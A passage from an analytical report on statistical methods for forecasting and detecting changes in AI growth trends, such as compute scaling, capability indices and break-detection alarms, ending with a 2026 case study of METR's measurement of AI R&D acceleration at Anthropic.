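where $m_R$ and $m_P$ are the two predictions for the year. In the compute example, reversion predicts 0.51 orders of magnitude of growth in the first year and persistence predicts 0.65. Suppose growth comes in exactly where reversion predicted, and $\sigma$ is 0.2. The gap between the predictions is 0.14, the odds are multiplied by $\exp(0.14^2/0.08)$, or about 1.3, and the weight on reversion goes from 50% to 56%.

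This is close to the best evidence the first year could reasonably provide. If reversion is true but growth that year is subject to an ordinary shock, there is a 36% chance that the data will favour persistence. The models become easier to tell apart only later, as the growth predicted by reversion keeps falling. If growth followed the reverting path exactly, the weight on reversion would be 73% after two years, 90% after three and 98% after four.

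That calculation assumes that training compute is known. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models for which it was already known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This error is 0.34 orders of magnitude, more than twice the gap that has to be detected in the first year.

The same arithmetic shows that the record since 2022 provides little evidence for choosing among the three scenarios. By September 2026, the central paths of the bearish and bullish scenarios are only 0.14 orders of magnitude apart, while nearly five years of shocks have accumulated to about 0.43. Even a result exactly on the bullish path would lower the odds in favour of the bearish scenario only from 15 to 1 to about 14 to 1. So the size of the largest runs gives anyone who still accepted the researchers' weights in 2022 almost no reason to change them. Evidence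 about chip production, power and budgets could justify changing the weights much sooner, since it bears directly on the reversion date.

### A trend that can change more than once

A fixed mixture assumes that one of the models is true throughout and that the forecaster doesn't know which. In a *regime-switching* model, the series can switch between fast and slow growth at any date. The economist James Hamilton introduced the best-known version in 1989 to describe US business cycles. He estimated that an expansion had about a 90% chance of continuing from one quarter to the next, and a recession about 75%.

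Let $p$ be the chance that fast growth continues for another year, and $q$ the chance that slow growth does. If the forecaster now thinks growth is in its fast regime with probability $\pi$, the probability for next year is

$$\pi' = p\,\pi + (1-q)(1-\pi)$$

If $q$ is 1, slow growth never ends. Epoch AI's projection resembles this case because each path slows once, at an unknown date, and then stays slow.

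Fixed mixtures and switching models respond differently to a surprise. Suppose several slow years have reduced the probability of fast growth to 1%, and compute then grows 4.5-fold in one year, which is the fast rate. With the slow rate at 1.5-fold and $\sigma$ at 0.2, that year is about 16 times as probable under fast growth. In a fixed mixture, the weight on fast growth rises from 1% to only 14%, because the earlier slow years still count against it. A switching model with $p$ and $q$ both at 0.9 allows for a return to fast growth, so its probability was already about 11% before the year began, and the same result raises it to 66%.

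Switching between regimes also narrows long forecasts, because fast and slow periods partly cancel. If the trend is equally likely to start in either regime and never switches, uncertainty about the regime contributes a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude after five years and 4.7 after twenty. With a 10% chance of switching each year, it contributes 1.0 after five years and 2.8 after twenty. These figures exclude ordinary shocks.

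OpenAI's pause in scaling up its models was temporary. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argued at the time that market pressure had left too little time to scale up the later stages of training, and that the next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute was also rising, from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025. If the estimates for both models are right, GPT-6 Astra used about 15 times as much training compute as GPT-4.5.

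Estimating the switching probabilities $p$ and $q$ is the hard part. Hamilton could estimate them from more than thirty years of quarterly data containing several recessions, but an AI forecaster has to assume them, much as Epoch AI's researchers assumed their weights. A switching model is still the better choice for a forecast that will be updated every year, because a fixed mixture can end up with nearly all its weight on a regime that has just ended.

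### When averaging makes a forecast too wide

A forecast is *calibrated* if outcomes fall inside its 90% ranges 90% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2010 that the average of several calibrated forecasts generally isn't calibrated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that this kind of averaging, called linear pooling, increases the variance and may produce forecasts that are neither calibrated nor as narrow as they could be.

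The reason is visible in an identity that holds for any outcome $y$:

$$\sum_i w_i (y - m_i)^2 = (y-M)^2 + \sum_i w_i (m_i - M)^2$$

If every forecaster is calibrated, the left side averages out to the variance within forecasts, so the average squared error of the pooled mean is the variance within forecasts *minus* the variance between them. The pooled mean is more accurate than a typical forecaster because averaging cancels some of the individual errors. But the pool's variance is the variance within forecasts *plus* the variance between them, so disagreement increases the pool's uncertainty even though it is a sign that the forecasters have different information to contribute.

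Suppose next year's capability score depends on three independent influences, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the effect of new chips, another knows the effect of new training methods, and nobody knows the third influence. Each forecaster is unsure about two influences and correctly states a variance of 2. The difference between their forecasts adds 0.5 on average, so an equal-weight pool has an average variance of 2.5. But the error of the pool's mean has a variance of 1.5, so the pool's 95% ranges are too wide and contain the outcome about 99% of the time.

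This result doesn't apply to a choice between persistence and reversion. If each has an even chance of being true, a forecaster who always used only one would see outcomes fall outside the 95% range about half the time. The components aren't calibrated, so the theorem's premise fails. The wide mixture is correct if its weights are correct. The problem arises when someone averages forecasts from several teams that have each already allowed for both possibilities, perhaps using different evidence.

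There are corrections for a pool that is too wide. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan discuss two. The *spread-adjusted pool* stretches or shrinks each component around its centre by a factor $c$ before averaging. The *beta-transformed pool* takes the pooled cumulative probability of each value, $\sum w_i F_i(y)$, and passes it through a further curve:

$$G(y) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\left(\sum_i w_i F_i(y)\right)$$

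$B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta variable, which lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 leaves the pool unchanged. Setting both to 2 narrows it, so the corrected 95% range is the plain pool's 81% range. Both corrections also work on a single forecast. Widening a random-walk forecast by a factor of 1.4, as Farmer and Lafond's results suggest, is a spread adjustment with $c = 1.4$.

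*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the beta-transformed pool to forecasts of when an event will happen, such as the date of a reversion. The method needs past forecasts and outcomes to estimate $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the weights. Weather services have plenty of both, but AI has not yet had one undisputed reversion. A forecaster could still guess at a correction, but this might make the combined forecast from rival models too narrow.

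### When the right model is missing

A high weight shows only that a model has done better than the others in the mixture, because Bayes' rule makes the weights add up to 1 whether or not any of the models is true. Suppose a forecaster considers only 4.5-fold and 1.5-fold annual growth, but compute actually grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5 is slightly closer to 1.5 than to 4.5. If the models assume yearly noise of 0.2 and growth is exactly 2.5-fold every year, each year multiplies the odds in favour of the slow model by 1.25. After ten years its weight has risen from 50% to 90%, even though its forecast has been too low every year.

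A forecaster can guard against this by checking whether outcomes keep falling on the same side of the forecast, and by giving some weight to outcomes that none of the models describes. In the five-year example, the two-model mixture gives about a one in 2,000 chance that compute grows more than eightfold a year. Moving a tenth of the weight to a broad distribution (with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude) raises that to about one in 100. The chance that compute less than triples in five years, as it might if investment collapsed, rises from about one in 5,000 to one in 120. Both outcomes are still unlikely, but one in 2,000 is hard to defend for eightfold annual growth, because OpenAI's researchers believed in 2018 that compute was already growing faster than that.

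## Statistical alarms: how soon a change can be seen

A forecaster who updates a mixture every year will eventually notice that growth has changed, but a regulator or investor who has to act on the change needs to notice sooner and to have a rule for when the evidence is strong enough. The usual rule compares new readings with the old trend and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a threshold. Lowering the threshold shortens the *detection delay*, the time between a break and the alarm, but also makes ordinary noise more likely to set off false alarms.

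Engineers measure both the frequency of false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change by the *average run length*, the expected number of readings before an alarm. According to the software company SAS, it should ideally be long while a process stays on target and short once the process has shifted. For a given method and amount of noise, an analyst can detect changes sooner only by accepting more false alarms.

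### The delay when the old trend is known

In the easiest case, the analyst knows both the old trend and the date it may have changed. Suppose an index grows by 15 points a year and has eight frontier readings a year. The analyst raises the alarm when growth since the suspected break differs from 15 points a year by at least two standard errors. Let $\delta$ be the change in slope, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $r$ the number of readings a year.

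If the reading errors are independent, all the new readings help to determine the new slope. After $T$ years its standard error is about $\sigma\sqrt{3/(rT^3)}$, and $\delta$ reaches two standard errors when

$$T = \left(\frac{12\,\sigma^2}{r\,\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

If the noise consists of permanent shocks, as in a random walk, only the total change since the break matters. The index is then $\delta T$ points away from where the old drift would have taken it, and the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, so

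$$T = \frac{4\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table uses reading errors of 3 points for the first formula and shocks of 5 points a year for the second.

| Change in growth | Delay with independent errors | Delay with permanent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles, to 30 points a year | 4.7 months | 5.3 months |
| Halves, to 7.5 points a year | 7.5 months | 21 months |
| Stops | 4.7 months | 5.3 months |

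The alarm has about a 50% chance of having gone off by these dates. Reaching an 80% chance takes about 25% longer if the errors are independent and twice as long if the shocks are permanent.

A halving of the trend's slope is harder to detect than a doubling because it changes the slope by half as much. It takes 1.6 times as long to detect if errors are independent, and four times as long if shocks are permanent. Even a complete stop is no easier to detect than a doubling. A forecaster who has seen no sign of a slowdown therefore has less reason to be confident that none has occurred than one who has seen no sign of a doubling.

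The delay depends more on the choice of model than on the amount of data. An analyst who assumes independent errors would report a halving after 7.5 months, while one who assumes permanent shocks would wait nearly two years. Twice as many readings would shorten the first delay by about a fifth and leave the second unchanged. If ECI growth fell from 14 points a year to the older rate of 6, the first formula would give a delay of about four months, assuming the typical miss of 1.2 points and a record every 53 days. The second would give a year, assuming permanent shocks of 4 points a year.

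These delays are underestimates because they assume the old trend is known exactly. If shocks are permanent and the analyst has to estimate the old drift from 3.5 years of data, the delay rises from 5.3 to 6.1 months for a doubling and from 21 to 43 months for a halving. With less than about 21 months of data from before the break, a halving would typically never reach two standard errors, because the estimate of the old drift would be too uncertain. The ECI's faster trend began in September 2024, so if it had halved in mid-2026, the analyst would have had only about that much data.

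### The cumulative-sum chart

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative-sum chart* in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It doesn't require a break date. The analyst supplies the normal average $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and converts each reading $x_i$ to $y_i = (x_i-\mu_0)/\sigma_0$. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the formulas for two running totals, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

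$$C_i^+ = \max\left(0,\; C_{i-1}^+ + y_i - k\right)$$

$$C_i^- = \max\left(0,\; C_{i-1}^- - y_i - k\right)$$

The allowance $k$ is usually half the shift the analyst wants to catch. On ordinary readings, it pulls both totals back towards zero. After a real shift, one total grows by a small amount per reading on average, and the analyst raises the alarm when that total passes a threshold $h$. Small deviations in the same direction can therefore add up to an alarm even if no single reading looks unusual.

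If the index is a random walk, $x_i$ should be the growth since the previous reading. With eight readings a year, growth per reading normally averages 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Doubling the growth rate shifts this average by 1.06 standard deviations, and halving it shifts the average by 0.53. For $k$ = 0.5 and $h$ = 5, SigmaXL, a software company, gives an average of 465 readings (58 years) between false alarms and 10.4 readings (about 16 months) to catch a shift of one standard deviation.

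Few people monitoring AI need such a low rate of false alarms. The next table uses a standard approximation to show how lower thresholds would perform for the same index, with $k$ still at 0.5.

| Threshold $h$ | Average time between false alarms | Delay for a doubling | Delay for a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 years | 6 months | 14 months |
| 3 | 7.4 years | 9 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 21 years | 11 months | 36 months |
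| 5 | 58 years | 14 months | 51 months |

A threshold of 3 seems a reasonable compromise for detecting an acceleration. Detecting a slowdown takes more than a year even at the lowest threshold. Tuning the chart to a halving, with $k$ at about 0.27 and false alarms still coming every 7.4 years, shortens the delay only from 24 months to 22.

An analyst who has reason to suspect a change can start the totals halfway to the threshold instead of at zero. In SigmaXL's figures, this reduces the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one in 430 readings. This would suit an analyst who starts a new chart when developers introduce a new training method. It helps little if the change comes years later, because by then the totals will usually have fallen back to zero.

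The input has to match the model. If errors around a line are independent, the analyst should add up distances from the line, because errors in neighbouring readings partly cancel in the growth figures. But distances from a line are a bad input for a random walk. After two years of unchanged drift, this index would typically be 7 points from its old line. An analyst who expected errors of 3 points would count every further reading at that distance as more than two standard deviations off, and would soon raise a false alarm.

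### Searching for the date of a break

The second procedure looks back over an existing series for a date when its behaviour changed. For a date fixed in advance, the analyst fits the data once without a break and once with separate coefficients before and after it. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives the test statistic as

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/k}{S_1/(n-m)}$$

$S_0$ and $S_1$ are the sums of squared errors without and with the break, $k$ is the number of coefficients allowed to change (not the chart's allowance), $n$ is the number of readings and $m$ is the number of coefficients in the model with the break. If only the growth rate can change, a test statistic above about 3.8 in a long series rejects constant growth at the 5% level. This threshold is the square of the usual cutoff of about two standard errors.

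An analyst who doesn't know the date of the change calculates $F$ for every plausible date and takes the largest value. The largest of many values tends to be high by chance, so the threshold has to be higher too. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives a threshold of 8.68 for one coefficient when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. The change must then reach about 2.9 standard errors instead of 2. In the worked case with permanent shocks and a known old drift, the higher threshold alone would lengthen the delay from 5.3 months to nearly 12 for a doubling and from 21 months to 46 for a halving.

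If a jump and a change of slope are both possible, the threshold for the equivalent statistic, which isn't divided by $k$, rises to 11.72. Andrews's thresholds also assume explanatory variables whose behaviour is stable over time. They suit a test on yearly growth rates, but not a test on a line fitted to the levels of an index, because the date is then an explanatory variable and it keeps rising.

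*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) shows that a test for a break needs a higher threshold when the date is chosen by searching the data. In 158 quarterly readings of US output from 1948 to 1987, breaks at five different dates looked significant by the usual 5% threshold of 3.1. Christiano then simulated 1,000 series that had no break but otherwise resembled the real one. The correct threshold was 5.5 for a date fixed in advance near the middle of the sample, and 10.2 for the best date from a search. The largest test statistic in the real data was 6.14, which a search would exceed more than 40% of the time in series with no break. The thresholds were higher still for simulated series with permanent shocks.

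Small samples also make the standard thresholds too lenient. In Hansen's example, a test on 52 years of quarterly US output gave a result that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time according to the tables, but 10.6% of the time in simulations matched to the data. A frontier AI series may have only 15 or 20 readings, so an analyst should simulate the threshold instead of taking it from a table.

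*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1995) extends the search to several breaks. The method tries every way of dividing the series into a given number of segments and chooses the one with the smallest total squared error. It reuses the fit of each possible segment, so the number of fits grows only with the square of the number of readings. To decide how many breaks there are, the analyst tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit significantly. The output is the break dates and separate coefficients for each segment. With 15 AI records, three segments would average five readings each, so noise could easily look like a break.

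Both searches work badly near the end of the series, which is their main weakness for early warning. Leaving out the last 15% of a 3.5-year record means ignoring possible breaks in the most recent six months. Hansen describes an alternative by Andrews that compares the latest few forecast errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. With 28 readings and a suspected change in the last four, there are 21 earlier stretches, and the result is significant at the 5% level only if at most one of them had errors as large.

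Van Norden (2010) points out in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* that this end-of-sample test also reacts when only the noise has grown. Analysts of time horizons would need to correct for this, because METR's measurements became less precise as its earlier task suite ran out of hard tasks. In van Norden's simulations on productivity data, the test detected a lasting 1.4-percentage-point change in growth within two years slightly more than half the time. For a change half as large, it needed five years to detect about half the cases. Halving the change therefore made the delay about 2.5 times as long, between the factors of 1.6 and four that the two formulas give.

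Economists were similarly slow to recognise a real acceleration in US productivity growth. Van Norden's literature review dates it to around 1995, but forecasters hardly changed their long-run estimates until 1999. As late as 1998, standard statistical tests still classified the improvement as part of the business cycle.

### Updating the probability of a change with each reading

A third approach gives a probability that the trend has changed, instead of a yes-or-no alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the *run length* $r$, the number of readings since the last change. The analyst supplies a model of the readings within a run, a distribution for the new growth rate after a change, and the *hazard* $H$, the chance of a change at each step.

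When a new reading arrives, the program first calculates how probable it was under each possible run length, using only the data from that run. Call this probability $\pi_r$. Each run length then splits into two possibilities. The run continues, with weight

$$P(r)\,\pi_r\,(1-H)$$

or it ends and a new run begins. Adding up the second possibility over all run lengths gives the weight on a change:

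$$\sum_r P(r)\,\pi_r\,H$$

The program divides all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. It then adds the reading to the data for each continuing run and forecasts the next reading as a weighted average of the forecasts for each run length. The forecast's range widens after a likely change because the new run has few data.

With a constant hazard $H$, the probability that a run has just ended is $H$, whatever the latest reading was. Evidence of a change appears only when later readings fit a new run better than the old one, so recognising even a large break takes at least one more reading.

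In a simplified example, the index is a random walk and the only possible change is a doubling of its growth, which the analyst expects about once in three years ($H$ = 1/24 per reading). Suppose every reading is exactly average for the true growth rate. Before any change, the analyst's probability that growth has doubled settles at about 6%. After a doubling, this probability passes 50% at the fourth reading (six months) and 90% at the seventh (10.5 months).

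If the only possible change is a halving, the probability takes 22.5 months to pass 90%. Before any change, it settles at 29% even though growth is exactly on trend, because each normal reading is only weak evidence against a halving. If the analyst assumes a lower hazard, expecting a change only once in ten years, the times to 90% rise to 15 months for a doubling and 39 months for a halving.

If the assumptions are right, at most one in ten alarms raised at 90% probability will be false. A probability is easier to interpret than a threshold on a chart, but nobody has observed enough changes in AI trends to estimate the hazard. A forecaster who accepts Lindy's law can let the hazard fall as the trend gets older.

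Such probabilities can also change drastically in hindsight. Van Norden cites a regime-switching model of US productivity. In September 2006 it gave a probability of well under 10% that growth had been in the slow regime at the start of that year. By December 2008 the probability for the same quarter was over 95%, and 15 months later it was below 60%.

### A simulated alarm for AI capability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a simpler alarm on simulated data. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty, with capability growth speeding up from 2027. Each model received scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The program estimated capability from these scores, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

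The program found a doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Detection was 27% faster than when only a quarter of the models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

That last result is almost exactly what the formula for independent errors predicts, since eight times the noise should multiply the delay by $8^{2/3}$, or four. With permanent shocks, the delay would be 64 times as long. The agreement is expected because the simulation gives each model's capability independent noise and includes no permanent shocks. The paper's example noise level of 0.05 units equals about 1.2 ECI points, which matches the typical distance of recent ECI records from their line. The delay of two to three months is therefore plausible if those distances are temporary errors, but too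 optimistic if they reflect lasting shocks.

Under the formula, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, but in the simulation it took almost as long. This is probably because the program compares the slope ratio with a fixed threshold without accounting for the ratio's uncertainty. A few noisy readings after a late bend can produce a very steep second line and trigger an alarm immediately.

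The same weakness would explain the method's 38% false-alarm rate, an average of rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6. A forecaster who had put the chance at 10% would then raise it to about 23%. The paper recommends using the alarm only to flag cases for further investigation, and calls for better methods from research on time series and sequential testing. The cumulative-sum chart is one such method, and the analyst can set its false-alarm rate in advance.

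### Missing records

The formulas so far assume that readings arrive at a constant rate, but how often records arrive depends on growth. If growth halves and each record is still as big an improvement as before, the next record takes three months instead of six weeks, so the first sign of the slowdown is that no record arrives after six weeks. If growth accelerates, records arrive sooner.

Slowdowns are even harder to detect when slower growth also produces fewer records. If the number of records changes in proportion to growth, the detection delay with independent errors rises from 7.5 to 9.4 months when growth halves, but falls from 4.7 to 3.7 months when it doubles. An analyst can recover some of the lost time by using the time since the last record as evidence.

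The simplest model for this is a *Poisson process*, in which records arrive at random with an average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of going $t$ years without one is $e^{-\lambda t}$. At eight records a year, a wait of at least 4.5 months has a 5% chance, and a wait of at least seven months has a 1% chance. If a slowdown means that the rate has halved, a wait of $t$ years multiplies the odds of a slowdown by $e^{\lambda t/2}$, which is 7.4 after six months. A forecaster who initially gave a slowdown a 10% chance would then give it a 45% chance.

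Adams and MacKay apply their method to the dates of British coal-mine explosions that killed at least ten men between 1851 and 1962. They treat the explosions as a Poisson process whose rate can change, so each week without an explosion slightly raises the probability that the rate has fallen. The same method could track AI records, using their dates in place of the explosion dates.

ECI records have arrived more evenly than a Poisson process implies. In a Poisson process with an average gap of 53 days, about a quarter of the gaps would be shorter than 16 days, but none of the twelve gaps between the 13 reasoning-model records was. Long gaps are probably rarer too, and the longest so far is 104 days. A wait of at least 159 days has a 5% chance under the Poisson formula, but its true chance is probably lower, so it would be stronger evidence of a change.

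A long gap without a new record wouldn't show what had slowed. Developers may have held back finished models, or testers may not have tested them yet. Counting the models that failed to set a record helps to distinguish these delays from slower progress. If one in three new flagship models normally sets a record, nine in a row would fail to do so only about 3% of the time. Nine such failures would suggest slower progress, whereas five months without any new flagship model could simply mean that release schedules had changed.

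Slower growth can also appear as new records that come as often as before but beat the previous record by less. An alarm based only on the time between records would miss this, so a good alarm also uses the size of each improvement.

### Repeated looks

Analysts of AI trends usually redraw the chart after every major release, and each new look is another chance for random variation to cross the alarm threshold. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate at each look has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm over five equally spaced looks at accumulating data, 19% over ten and 25% over twenty. With eight readings a year, twenty looks take two and a half years. If the analyst never stops looking, a false alarm is eventually certain. Testing several indices, or several groups of models within one index, further raises the chance of a false alarm.

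The stricter threshold for an unknown break date corrects for searching many dates in one data set, but not for repeating the search when the next reading arrives. The cumulative-sum chart accounts for repeated looks, because its average run length is calculated assuming a check after every reading. An analyst who prefers an ordinary test can decide in advance how many times to look and use a stricter threshold for every look.

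An alarm can also disappear when new or revised data arrive. Van Norden repeated the end-of-sample test on Canadian productivity data as they stood in each quarter from 1990 to 2009, and found that evidence of a break often vanished abruptly when new figures came out. Some of the strongest evidence was for a change in early 1999, and it lasted until statisticians revised the output figures in May 2002. AI indices change similarly when their makers add benchmarks or alter the statistical model, so an analyst should rerun the test on the revised series before relying on an old alarm.

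The baseline period used to define the old trend also has to stay fixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a rule for AI that speeds up AI research, under which a model crosses the threshold if it makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. On the assumed index with independent errors, a change that large would show in about two months, so three months is long enough to confirm it. But if the growth rate doubled every year and analysts always compared it with the year before, they would measure a ratio of 2 every time and never trigger the rule, although growth would pass five times its original rate in a little over two years.

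## A live test: the acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic and METR tried to measure a change in growth while it was still under way. Their main data were the AECI scores of Anthropic's own models, and their main statistic was the slope ratio. To calculate it, an analyst fits two straight lines that meet at the suspected date of the break, $T$:

$$y(t) = \begin{cases} a + b_1(t-T) & \text{before } T \\ a + b_2(t-T) & \text{after } T \end{cases} \qquad R = \frac{b_2}{b_1}$$

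The growth rates before and after the break are $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the slope ratio is $R = b_2/b_1$. A ratio of 2 means that the company's best models now improve as much in one year as they used to in two. The calculation includes only record-setting models.

Anthropic watches the ratio because AI that speeds up its own development could produce dangerous abilities with little warning. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, points out that the ratio reflects the research that went into a model, not what the model will add to later research. If a new model makes Anthropic's researchers faster, the ratio can't reflect that speedup until the company has trained the model's successors.

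### One model above the line

Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and found growth of 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later and scored about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of it. ECI records typically deviate from their own trend line by about 1.2 points. If AECI scores are about as noisy, chance is unlikely to explain a 5.8-point gap.

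But one data point can't show what kind of break occurred. If growth sped up when Opus 4.6 came out, it must have risen to about 48 points a year, a slope ratio of 3.6. If it sped up six months before Mythos, it only had to rise to 25 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. If Mythos was a one-time jump, the growth rate didn't change.

Anthropic then released a smaller model, Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about 1.0 point above the old line. This score couldn't rule out a speed-up that was just beginning, because Opus 4.7 came out too soon to have gained much from research done with Mythos. Some readers still took the score as evidence that research had not sped up and that Mythos was simply bigger.

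Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of its slope ratio because the model scored below Mythos and so did not set a record. After a large jump, counting only records discards evidence of normal growth. For five months after Mythos, this rule would have excluded any model exactly on the old trend line. The rule can also hide a failure. If Mythos had landed 5.8 points below the line, it would have scored about 3.5 points less than a typical Opus 4.6 and never entered the calculation.

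That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations for the acceleration. Mythos could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after falling behind. It could also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it couldn't keep increasing at that rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. AI could have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case more such gains would follow. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

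Todd doubted the last explanation because the estimated productivity gains were too small. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the true figure at about 1.6. Research also needs compute, so Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain in labour would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold.

Todd also listed results that would help decide the matter, and two of them are now available. The first was Mythos's time horizon at 80% reliability, which Todd expected to be around 6 hours if the AECI score was right. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives METR's figure as 4 hours, below that forecast but well above the 1 hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6. The second was whether the next big releases would beat the trend on the public ECI. Claude Fable 5 beat it by only half a point in June, and GPT-6 Astra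 was about on it in September.

Outside estimates had placed Mythos on the trend line for the public scale. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that these estimates were converted from the same AECI score so that Mythos could be compared with models from OpenAI and Google. So Mythos was far above Anthropic's own trend line but close to the industry's, and this difference came up again in the autumn.

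### Estimates close to two

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the existing models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. Anthropic also relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarized the results.

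By July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thought that individual researchers were already working much faster. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if each researcher's output doubled, the pace of progress would less than double, because compute would not double with it.

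Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August. According to Benzinga (2026), the company did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but it had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less clear-cut, with a central estimate of the speedup factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

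METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. No published measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

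### METR's assessment of November 2026

The fullest measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, and notes that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

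METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

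The main public evidence is therefore the slope ratio. METR estimates that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. dprkay puts the trend since then on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. The table compares METR's estimate with its earlier estimates and its alternatives. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from thezvi, the figure for Haiku 5.5 from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the alternatives from Bot Mutiny.

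| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR staff's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95% interval describes the uncertainty within one analysis. It comfortably excludes a ratio of 1, but at least one alternative analysis gave a ratio of 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration. An outsider who wanted to know whether growth had sped up would learn more from the reasons for choosing one analysis over another than from the interval.

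Detecting the acceleration took about as long as the theory predicts. The first clear sign came six months after the estimated break, and METR's estimate came 13 months after it. In the earlier example, the cumulative-sum charts took 6 to 14 months to detect a doubling.

METR might not have detected a slowdown of similar proportions. Its interval extends about 0.65 either side of its centre, and most of that uncertainty probably comes from the later slope, which has only a year of data behind it. If the company's rate of progress had halved instead, and the later slope was known no better, the interval would have run from about −0.15 to 1.15. That range includes 1, the value for no change, so METR would have had to report that the data were consistent with no change.

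### A jump or a steeper slope

METR's two lines meet at the break, so its method can't represent a jump directly. Suppose that growth stayed at $b_1$ throughout and that the only change was a jump of $J$ points. A line from the break to a model released $s$ years later then gives a slope ratio of

$$R = 1 + \frac{J}{b_1 s}$$

The apparent acceleration shrinks as time passes, because the same jump is spread over a longer period. With Anthropic's earlier growth rate of 13.6 points a year, a break in October 2025 and a jump of 5.8 points, the ratio is 1.9 in April 2026, 1.4 in October 2026 and 1.2 a year after that. (A least-squares fit to evenly spaced models would give about 1.5 in October 2026.)

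The figure of at least 1.5 Anthropic published in September is therefore close to what Mythos alone would produce. A ratio of 1.9 is harder to explain this way, because a pure jump would have to be almost 14 points, more than twice Mythos's lead. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

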